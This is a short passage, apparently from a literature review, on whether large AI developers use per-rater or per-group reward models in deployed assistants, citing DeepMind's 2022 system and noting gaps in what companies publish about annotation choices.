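None of these studies documents a large developer using per-rater or per-group reward models in a deployed assistant in 2025 or 2026. The closest example from a large developer is DeepMind's 2022 system, and Bakker and colleagues wrote that it would need considerable work on its risks before anyone deployed it.

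Chua and colleagues still describe fitting one reward model to pooled judgements as typical in 2026, and Raj calls it the standard objective. But academics know only what companies publish about their systems, and Coyne notes that technical reports often give partial reasons for annotation choices, or none at all, so a company could have kept its raters separate without saying so publicly.
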